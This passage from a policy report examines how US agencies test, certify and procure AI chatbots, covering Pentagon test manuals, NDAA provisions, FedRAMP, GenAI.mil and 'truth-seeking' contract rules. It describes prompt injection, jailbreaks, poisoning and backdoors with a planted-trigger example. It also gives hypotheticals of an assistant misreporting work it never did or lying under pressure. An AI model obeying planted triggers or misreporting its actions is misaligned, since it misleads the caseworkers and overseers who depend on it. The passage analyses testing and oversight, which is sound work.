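The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns through trial and error from rewards. The manual therefore excludes most modern chatbots, both because they are generative AI and because developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning.

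The department promised to update the manual once test procedures for these technologies mature. As of July 2026 it had not amended the manual, according to its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which uses the department's newer name, the Department of War. No other manual on the list has a title about testing generative AI. A general manual on operational testing of software, issued the same day as the AI manual, presumably still applies to chatbots.

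Guidance on developmental testing leaves a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can alter them. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs where possible, and making sure each requirement is testable. The guidebook describes language models but defers "emerging issues" in testing generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. Its plans for those releases do not mention agents.

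The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer guide to testing AI between February 2025 and April 2026.

The guidebook also covers the test strategy frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the department's adoption of AI. The frameworks have four focus areas, and the guidebook uses them to make recommendations on how people and AI systems work together. Under Manual 5000.101, the CDAO issues guidance and best practices for testing AI, while operational testers must follow the manual's procedures. The CDAO's advice could therefore help a team test a chatbot, but it wouldn't replace the missing operational procedure.

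The delay has good technical reasons. An image of a tank has one correct label, so testers can mark each answer. An agent that plans a fuel delivery makes a long series of choices, and whether it was right to send the trucks north may depend on what it does 20 steps later. Testers therefore have to judge the whole outcome, often in a simulation that responds to the agent's actions. Their independent test set has to be a collection of situations, which takes far more work to build than a set of labeled images.

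It is still odd that, on paper, a program that only labels vehicles faces more specific operational tests than an agent that can plan and carry out a task.

### How many trials does a rare failure take?

Whatever the procedure, testers must decide how many trials to run. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must fall to 5% or less, which gives:

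*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The required number of failure-free trials is always close to 3/*p*, which rearranges the rule of thumb that bounded the housing assistant's error rate. If one of 299 trials fails, the test no longer shows with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To allow for one failure, testers would have to plan for 473 trials.

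The assumption that test trials are independent is often the weakest one. Suppose the Army collects 300 images, ten from each of 30 flights, and the software fails on all ten images from a flight if the light is bad and on none otherwise. The testers then have 30 independent trials instead of 300. If the light is bad on one flight in 100, they have a 26% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

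The formula also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose the software never fails in clear weather but fails on 20% of images in snow, and snow accounts for 5% of its use. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100, but even a million trials in clear weather would not produce a failure. If testers suspect that snow causes problems, 14 trials in snow give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Choosing the right conditions can therefore reduce the number of trials far more than the formula suggests, but only for dangers the testers have thought of.

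Testers must also recognize each failure when it happens, which is easy when the system mislabels a tank but hard when it writes a long, plausible supply plan that contains a flaw. The system must not change after the test or behave differently because it is being tested.

These numbers are manageable for one product, but running 299 trials on each of the 100,000 agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil would take 29.9 million runs. Computers could handle that, but if a person needed five minutes to check each result, checking them all would take about 2.5 million hours. The department could group similar agents and test a few from each group, or have another model mark the results and check a sample of its marks. Either method would rely on an assumption that also needs testing.

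### Section 1533: a framework due in 2027

In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy, Congress has ordered the department to develop a more general method. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team led by the CDAO to write a standardized framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, as well as guidelines for models it is considering. The requirement covers generative AI.

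The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, security requirements, methods and time periods for validation, and requirements to document how a model was developed and to comply with ethical principles. It must also include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so that the department doesn't have to repeat every test. Congress did not list honesty or goal robustness, but the team may add other elements it considers appropriate.

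| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on AI in each functional area |
| June 1, 2027 | Complete the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Close the team, having named a successor by June 30 |

A major AI system must meet three conditions. It has at least 500 users in the department each year. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's internal functions, such as personnel management. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose security category is high-impact or whose compromise would cause serious harm. ("High-impact" here is a computer security category, not OMB's label of the same name.) Systems used only for research or testing do not count.

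GenAI.mil easily passes the user threshold and probably meets the other conditions. If so, the department could complete its first assessment just over two years after the platform opened and still comply with the law.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the schedule may be too slow because developers release new frontier models many times a year. They also question the threshold of 500 users, since some of the most powerful and consequential systems may be available to only a few people. The mandatory assessment would not cover a targeting tool used by 40 trained analysts, but it might cover a chatbot that helps thousands of clerks write emails. They accept that Congress had reason not to set performance thresholds in law, since the thresholds could soon become outdated, but they want more guidance on undefined terms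 such as "governance structures".

It is unclear whether the department set up the team by June 1, 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues discussed the deadline but did not report whether the department had met it. The act requires a briefing to the congressional defense committees within 30 days of the team's creation but no public announcement, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that the department missed the deadline.

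The team's work may also conflict with the department's priorities. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to revise its procurement processes so that it can adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended in early October 2026, eight months before the assessment framework is due.

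According to Lawfare, the same act separately requires intelligence agencies to track qualities of their AI systems such as safety and trustworthiness, and to develop risk-based testing standards for common uses.

### What Congress may add for 2027

Draft provisions for the next NDAA would speed up deployment while requiring more reporting of failures. In May 2026 a subcommittee published its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1512 of that draft would have the CDAO create a framework for putting AI systems on shared platforms such as GenAI.mil within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to include security tests and technical assessments and comply with all applicable test rules. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so requiring compliance would add little for a new chatbot unless the department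 first adopted test rules for generative AI. The draft would also require the CDAO to measure how long evaluation and deployment take and to report each year on progress toward the 30-day goal.

Section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including near misses that could have caused significant harm and cases in which a system operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails. If a similar program had covered the housing assistant, closing applications without permission would have counted as an incident even if every closure was correct. The reports would come only after staff had begun using a system, but testers could use them to decide which conditions to try next. Section 1513 would require new policies, including test requirements, for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions about the use of force.

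None of this had become law by September 2026, when the watchdog group POGO reviewed the bill's progress. The House had passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22. A Senate vote to bring its own version to the floor had failed, and negotiators from the two chambers were preparing to write a joint text, which may differ from the May draft.

### A smaller operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is responsible for updating Manual 5000.101, is much smaller than when it issued the manual. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failed tests. The military services' own agencies run operational tests, and DOT&E reviews their plans and results for programs on its oversight list. It reports to the defense secretary and Congress, so its findings don't go through the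 service that wants the weapon.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found redundant and nonessential functions that no statute required and hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. According to the document, the office would keep its core statutory role, and the department would save more than $300 million a year.

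The cut reduced authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's figures appear in a letter from critics in Congress, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published. The number of people who left was probably smaller, since the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the cut, a defense official told DefenseScoop. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173, for several reasons, according to GAO. The number of programs per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to nearly six.

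GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, including programs outside their expertise. The letter quotes GAO's warning of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. AI programs are particularly vulnerable to these problems, because a reviewer who has spent a career on radar may not notice that a developer has tuned its model on the test set.

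The department has some case for the cuts, since the services still run their own tests and an extra layer of review can delay useful systems as well as bad ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that former senior officials thought the cuts could speed up weapons deliveries, though at the risk of losing independent oversight. The findings quoted in the letter from Senator Warren's office concern reduced capacity and increased risk, and none identifies a weapon that reached troops with a fault the larger office would have caught. But according to the letter, the department had not justified the reorganization or supplied an analysis that Congress required by May 2026, so outsiders cannot check the claimed savings or compare them with the added risk.

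DOT&E kept its legal powers after the cuts. According to the letter, the FY2026 NDAA requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But oversight is uncertain for programs that no law explicitly tells DOT&E to oversee. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route for acquiring new equipment. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programs. A chatbot that the department buys as a commercial service may be even less likely to appear on the list.

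DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a Q&A page on its test policies, states that the office may keep AI-enabled programs under oversight until the updated test process has been shown to work. That would be a sensible use of a small staff, but it is optional, and each program kept under oversight leaves less staff time for the others.

Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website. In the August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the annual reports, which were unclassified, and argued that Congress had always intended the public to have them. The passage they quote from the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of a restricted report, which is not quite a duty to publish one. If DOT&E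 evaluates a language model, Congress may therefore receive the results without the public learning whether the model passed.

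## Security authorization and bans by country of origin

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests doesn't cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil, but they still had to pass a security review. Reviewers check who can log in, how the system stores data, what it logs and how its operators fix known flaws. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk by signing the authorization to operate. The authorization means that the system protects its data about as well as the rules require, but it is almost no evidence that the model's answers are correct or honest.

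The government also bans some models because of the country they come from, whatever a test might find.

### How FedRAMP certifies a cloud service

A commercial chatbot usually runs on cloud servers outside the agency. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. Its current rules took effect on July 4, 2026. They opened the 20x review path, previously a pilot, to all providers, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older path, Rev5, on June 11, 2027.

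A provider on the 20x path gets listed on FedRAMP's marketplace and picks a certification class from A to D. These classes replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels. The provider documents how it meets each rule, usually hires an independent assessor, and submits a package it verified within the past seven days. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require more evidence for higher classes.

| Evidence | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
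|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment from the past three months | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated checks of each security indicator | Optional | At least one, recommended | At least two | At least four |
| Past results for each indicator | Optional | Recommended | Six months | 18 months |

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators, five of them optional. Providers must, for example, log changes to the service, limit network traffic, give users only the access they need, and test whether they can recover from an incident. None of the 46 indicators mentions AI or model output.

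FedRAMP has processed some AI services faster but has not tested them differently. In August 2025 it began to prioritize chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. Under the criteria in FedRAMP (2025), a service needed business features such as single sign-on, a guarantee to keep customers' data separate, and either demand from five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to be on sale through GSA and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None of the criteria covered the quality or safety of the answers. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that the service had reached the Moderate level.

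FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" instead of an "authorization". *What's Changing in 2026*, published by FedRAMP, explains that too many people inside and outside government took "authorization" to mean "a blanket risk acceptance" for every agency. Each agency must still complete its own authorization to operate.

However, an agency may not require extra materials from a certified service unless its head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP, under FedRAMP's agency rules (FedRAMP, 2026). This spares vendors from answering a different questionnaire for every agency. But a security officer who wants to know how often a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document may need that finding before requiring the vendor to provide those figures. The rule presumably doesn't affect the separate testing rights in GSA's contract clause.

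### Defense impact levels

The Defense Department grades cloud environments by impact level. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest level for sensitive, non-public, unclassified data. The level depends on how sensitive the data is, so two chatbots that plan fuel deliveries with the same data need the same level, even if one makes worse plans.

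When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it announced that Level 5 certification made the tools "secure for operational use". A logistics officer could easily misread that to mean that someone had tested the tools on logistics work.

To speed up these decisions, Congress used Section 1521 of the FY2026 defense authorization act to set mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud services (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

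### Two models behind the same controls

Suppose the housing agency is considering two assistants that run on the same certified cloud. Assistant A accurately reports which documents it opened and ignores any instructions in an applicant's letter. Assistant B reports reading bank statements it never opened, and it recommends approval whenever a letter contains the hidden sentence "This applicant qualifies."

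A security assessor finds that caseworkers log in to both assistants the same way and that both assistants can open only the files for the claim at hand. The cloud encrypts the data, keeps the logs and restores the backups equally well for each. All 46 indicators come out the same because they describe the service around the model. An official who would authorize A on this evidence has the same grounds to authorize B.

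The controls do limit the harm B can cause. A planted instruction can't make it fetch another applicant's file if its account has no access to that file. A cryptographic integrity check would also reveal whether someone had swapped the model file after the developer sealed it, but not what the developer had trained into the model. FedRAMP requires providers to identify and reduce supply chain risks. A strict assessor might take that to include a model with a planted fault, but a less strict one could certify the service without asking it any questions.

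### Attacks that change what a model does

Some security tests cover a model's behavior, because the attacks they test for work by changing the model's outputs. Congress named several of these attacks in sections 1512 and 1513 of the FY2026 act.

| Attack | How it works | How a tester might look for it | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions ("prompt injection") | Text in a document or web page gives the model orders | Hide orders in sample files and count how often the model obeys | 1512 |
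| Jailbreak | A user words a request so that the model ignores its limits | Try many wordings and adapt them | 1512 |
| Poisoned training data | Someone adds examples that teach the model a fault | Trace the data's sources; test the subjects most at risk | 1513 |
| Tampering | Someone alters the finished model | Compare it with the developer's sealed copy; repeat earlier tests | 1512 and 1513 |
| Backdoor | The model misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears | Search for triggers; examine the model's parameters and training data | Neither, by that name |

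The housing agency could test whether the assistant obeys planted instructions by hiding one in copies of its 300 closed cases. If the assistant obeys in six, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. That rate might be tolerable for ordinary errors, but attackers can keep trying. If 50 applicants each use a different wording, and each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Others can then copy the wording that worked. The agency therefore learns more from a tester who keeps adapting the attack than from the average success rate of a fixed list of attacks.

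Backdoors are much harder to find. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. An independent test set of real housing files would almost certainly not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model could still score perfectly. Testers who can examine the parameters and training data have a better chance, but Letson and colleagues noted that GSA's June draft expressly let contractors withhold model parameters and source code.

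### What sections 1512 and 1513 require

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) orders the defense secretary to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI. Besides the attacks in the table, the policy must address data leaks, theft of a model through repeated queries, and harmful code hidden in the file that stores a model. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring, so that systems resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Congress left the content of those standards to the department, so a policy could meet the law without limiting how often planted instructions may succeed in a test, or without requiring a chatbot to pass such a test before anyone uses it.

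U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework and change its purchasing rules so that companies that develop or host its AI must follow it. The strictest requirements, for systems that the most capable attackers would want, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The framework covers training data, model parameters and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness, which an attacker can alter to hide a fault in the model. The secretary must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

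Both sections are mainly about protecting AI from people who might corrupt or steal it, and section 1513 expressly includes the department's own staff. A model that misreports its work because of ordinary training, not an attack, would not obviously violate either section.

The section 1512 policy and a progress update to Congress on section 1513 were both due by June 16, 2026, 180 days after the act became law. A wider report on the department's AI security was due by August 31. Section 1513 sets no date for finishing the framework. Neither section requires the department to publish any of these documents, so it could meet every deadline without telling the public what attacks a chatbot must withstand.

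The act protects some of the people who could run the tests. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, without first giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. The protection covers teams that support operational testing, so it may matter more now that the Pentagon's test office has shrunk.

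FedRAMP's indicators include no equivalent requirement for civilian agencies. An agency could use its testing rights under GSA's clause to look for planted instructions, but it doesn't have to.

### Country of origin as a substitute for testing

Section 1532 of the same act bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI systems from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, as well as systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training, evaluation and some national security work such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

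GSA went further in its March 2026 draft. It defined "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States" and banned all others from GSA contracts. The ban covered any component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, so it would have excluded a British company's search tool as well as a Chinese model. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, objected to the restriction.

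The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law. Under the draft, no foreign government should be able to compel the release of U.S. government data, and no company controlled by an adversary government should develop or run the core model. Contractors could use incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components, if these created no security risk or foreign control.

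GSA's final clause still contains terms on origin and foreign control, but contractors don't have to pass them down the supply chain for some open models. Will reported that the exception covers "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, parameters, code and training data, but not models that are only open-weight.

Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, retrains it on US housing law and runs it in Virginia. The March draft would have banned the product. The June draft would have counted it against the contractor's duty to maximize American models if the Chinese government controlled the developer. Under the final clause, the terms on foreign control still apply down the supply chain, but they might not if the developer had also published its code and training data. GSA may have made this distinction because outsiders can inspect published data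 for poisoned examples, although inspecting trillions of words is a huge job.

Backdoors are the best argument for bans by origin. If a tester can't realistically find a backdoor's trigger, it makes sense to ask who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. A foreign government might also order a developer to hand over data or alter a later version, which testing the current version can't rule out. A ban is also easy to apply, since an office with no AI specialists can look up where a company is incorporated.

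Yet a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular job. The same company can release one version that follows planted instructions and another that resists them. Anyone can put poisoned text on the web, where an American developer may collect it, and a model can acquire a hidden objective in training without any foreign government's help. The risk to data also depends heavily on who runs the servers. A Chinese open-weight model on an isolated government computer, for example, can't send anything to Beijing. Will reported that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, writing about GSA's clause, said obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

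These arguments support a ban as a precaution against sabotage, but they do not support testing other models less. Congress asked for more evidence even though the act had already banned many models from "foreign countries of concern". The report due in August 2026 had to assess the risks of AI software used by the department, including models from those countries. The department has also designated the American developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, during a dispute over contract terms.

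### ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil

On August 31, 2026, the Defense Department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, which had launched on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini. OpenAI had announced its part of the work just under seven months earlier, on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Engineers spent part of that time building a version separate from commercial ChatGPT. In June, an OpenAI official expected that version to be ready in early July. Tucker reported "months of security testing" but did not say how many.

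A former defense official who had worked on such tests told Tucker that the Defense Information Systems Agency generally builds the environment in which the model will run, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. The testers might look for ways out by giving the model a chance to escape and watching what it does, which would test its behavior, or they might only inspect the environment's barriers. The official wasn't describing the review of ChatGPT itself, so it is unclear which of these, if either, the NSA did for ChatGPT Mil.

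Even less is public about Grok. Pentagon officials signed an agreement with its developer, xAI, around the time GenAI.mil launched, and the product arrived more than eight months later under the name Starshield AI. On the day of the ChatGPT launch, Tucker reported that no deployment of Grok had yet been announced.

In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War says the product is accredited at Impact Level 5 and recommends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. In its release on Grok, the department reports the same accreditation and promises that the product will help troops carry out missions "faster and with greater precision". An operational test could check that promise, but the department cites none. Neither release names a security test, a result or the official who accepted the remaining risk.

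The department has good reason to keep some of this secret, since a list of successful attacks would help future attackers. It could still publish the kinds of attack its testers tried, the number of attempts and whether they tested the models on the tasks it recommends. Officials told Tucker that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, which reduces the risk, but a bad supply plan can also do serious harm.

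The department's section 1512 report to Congress on gaps in its defenses against AI-specific threats was also due on August 31.

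## Honesty, and the US rule that models be "truth-seeking"

A security review can establish that nobody has tampered with a chatbot, but not that its statements are honest. The US purchasing rule that comes closest to requiring honesty is a December 2025 policy under which contracts for language models must address "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. In practice, the policy mostly leads agencies to ask whether answers are correct, which doesn't establish whether the model gave them honestly.

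### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and neutrality

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. Political neutrality means treating parties and viewpoints evenly, such as drafting a speech as readily for one party as for the other.

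The housing assistant could run into all of these cases:

| Case | Correct? | Honest? | What could reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the income limit wrong and applies it sincerely | No | Yes | The official limit |
| It represents an applicant as ineligible but writes "eligible", which happens to be right | Yes | No | Its answer when it has no reason to mislead |
| It states a filing deadline as certain when it is little better than guessing | Perhaps | Not about its confidence | Many such answers, checked against the facts |
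| A caseworker asks whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression | Historians disagree | Yes, if the answer matches the model's own assessment | Expert review, since no answer key exists |
| It reports checking bank statements it never opened | The decision may be; the report is not | No, unless it lost track | The system's log, and what the assistant had been told |

An assistant can correctly answer "eligible" by accident. Suppose it has the wrong income limit and internally judges an applicant ineligible, but approves the claim anyway because it has standing instructions to reduce denials. The applicant does qualify, so the approval passes an accuracy test. Once someone corrects the limit, the assistant will still approve applicants it judges ineligible, and those approvals will be wrong.

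A confident guess is dishonest if the model is internally less confident than it sounds. If the assistant internally gives the deadline a 40% chance of being right but calls it certain, it misrepresents its confidence even if the date is correct. If it gives such answers a 95% chance of being right and only 60% are, it is honest but badly calibrated. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell the two cases apart.

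Parts of the New Deal question have correct answers, such as the unemployment rate in 1937, but the overall verdict is still disputed. A model could honestly take a side, though it might then fail a neutrality test. It would be dishonest if it presented the matter as settled while internally representing it as open.

### What the order and the OMB memorandum require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23. It directs agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires LLMs to answer factual prompts truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars them from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity,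 equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle, the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments, by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. It has no similar provision for truth-seeking, so vendors can't excuse a model's false answers by documenting them.

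OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which puts the order into effect, on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers any LLM an agency procures, whatever its planned use, so it applies to the general chatbots that fall outside the high-impact rules. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They need to add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though at the latest before exercising an option to extend.

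National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can. The memorandum still covers the military departments' other systems, including routine administrative ones such as payroll, which the statute doesn't define as national security systems. Models acquired under a free, open-source license are also exempt, but agencies should still look into whether they fit the principles.

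Agencies must request four things from every LLM vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for "enhanced" disclosures:

- how the developer trained and instructed the model, including anything that affects how factual its answers are;
- the results of the vendor's own evaluations;
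- tools for controlling the model and comparing its outputs;
- changes that a reseller or integrator made to somebody else's model.

The word "honesty" appears only once, among these optional evaluation results. OMB suggests vendor scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous and straightforward questions, but doesn't define honesty. Because of the "or", a vendor could fully meet the request with accuracy scores alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the guidance doesn't ban any particular LLM and only requires vendors to supply information.

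The strongest part of the memorandum is its materiality rule, which says agencies should state in the contract which disclosure requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring also warns contractors of liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. A vendor could be penalized for lying about its model's test results, but not for truthfully disclosing poor honesty scores.

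The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so agencies could still be bound by the two principles after the instructions for applying them have expired.

### How the Energy Department applies the principles

On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers an acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), with a ready-made contract clause. It applies where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, which seems narrower than OMB's "any LLM". It for now excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the principles to research.

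For example, an office that wants an assistant to answer questions about energy grants completes an impact assessment before inviting offers. The solicitation should include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, which is more than OMB requires. Before anyone uses the assistant, it must undergo validation testing for "accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness", a list that does not include honesty.

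The clause also makes truth-seeking easier for a contractor to promise. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual answers, not that the answers are factual. The order's duty to acknowledge uncertainty becomes mainly a duty to document the subjects in which the system is less reliable. That could help a careful user, but an applicant couldn't learn from a list of weak subjects that a particular answer was a guess.

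Two provisions deal more directly with honesty. The contractor may not configure the system so that it "obscures or misrepresents" the limits of its reliability or authority. The contractor must also make reasonable corrections, at no extra cost, when the government reports "repeated or systemic inaccurate or misleading outputs". For example, if the grants assistant kept reporting that it had searched a database that was offline, the department could demand a fix, but someone would have to notice the false reports first.

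The contractor does most of the checking. It evaluates the system for political and demographic bias, re-verifies compliance every year and gives the department summaries on request. If the contractor doesn't correct a violation within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The department also gets advance written notice of changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, whereas GSA's clause gives a contractor seven days to report a problem after identifying it.

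### From the principles to "reasonable efforts"

GSA took three attempts to turn the same principles into a standard contract term. In its March 2026 draft, GSA copied both almost word for word but asked contractors only to "make commercial efforts" to follow them. The June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance. According to Jenner & Block, this was the only area in which the June draft was stricter than the March draft. GSA also removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, and listed the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, such as its choice of training data.

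The final clause, as Will quotes it, requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual prompts and to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It still uses "must" for acknowledging uncertainty. The sentence no longer includes the order's requirement that models "be truthful", though the government may still test for truthfulness.

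The softer wording is easier to enforce in one respect, because a court can examine what a contractor did, while no developer can ensure that a model never states a falsehood. But a contractor could make every reasonable effort and still deliver a model that often misreports its own work. It is also unclear whether the clause alone satisfies M-26-04, which requires contracts to address compliance with the principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can retreat from those principles.

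### Is a truth-seeking test an honesty test?

An official might reasonably argue that testing for truth-seeking already tests for honesty. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully.
2. Testers can check this by comparing its answers with known facts.
3. A dishonest model would give false answers, so it would fail.
4. A model that is honest in the test will also be honest at work, including about what it has done.

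If all four hold, a model that passes is honest.

The order requires truthful answers, but "truthful" can mean either sincere or correct. The best evidence that it means sincere is the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty, since a model that does so seems to be reporting on itself. But that requirement depends on gaps in the available information, not on the model's own confidence. For example, nothing in the order clearly requires a model to disclose that it is unsure of a well-documented income limit.

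Comparing answers with known facts is a sound way to measure accuracy, but the resulting score mixes errors with lies. Suppose a model represents a yes-or-no fact correctly with probability *a* and contradicts its own representation with probability *l*, independently of whether the representation is right. Its statement is correct if it is right and honest, or wrong and dishonest:

share of correct statements = *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*l*

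On true-or-false questions, a model that believes the right answer 90% of the time and lies at random 10% of the time would score 82%, the same as a model that is right 82% of the time and never lies. The agency could make the second model more accurate by giving it better documents, but that wouldn't stop the first from lying.

The claim that a dishonest model would fail also assumes that the test gives the model a reason to lie, which a factual quiz usually doesn't. The housing assistant may state the income limit correctly every time a tester asks, then misstate it when its instructions reward fast approvals.

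Test results are even weaker evidence of how honest an assistant will be in daily work, because answer keys cover facts about the world, not the assistant's own actions. In its March and June drafts, GSA tried to make those actions visible by requiring systems to summarize their intermediate steps. But if the model writes the summary, the summary may also be false, so someone has to check it against the log.

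High accuracy is still some evidence of honesty, since a model that scores 99% can't have lied often about the tested facts under the tested conditions. To learn more about the model's honesty, a buyer has to test it under different conditions.

### Giving a model a reason to lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a way to do that. The name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The researchers first give the model a "pressure prompt" that gives it an incentive to lie about a proposition. They then ask about the same proposition three times without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. Another language model classifies the replies under strict rules, so a hedge such as "some people say" doesn't count as taking a position.

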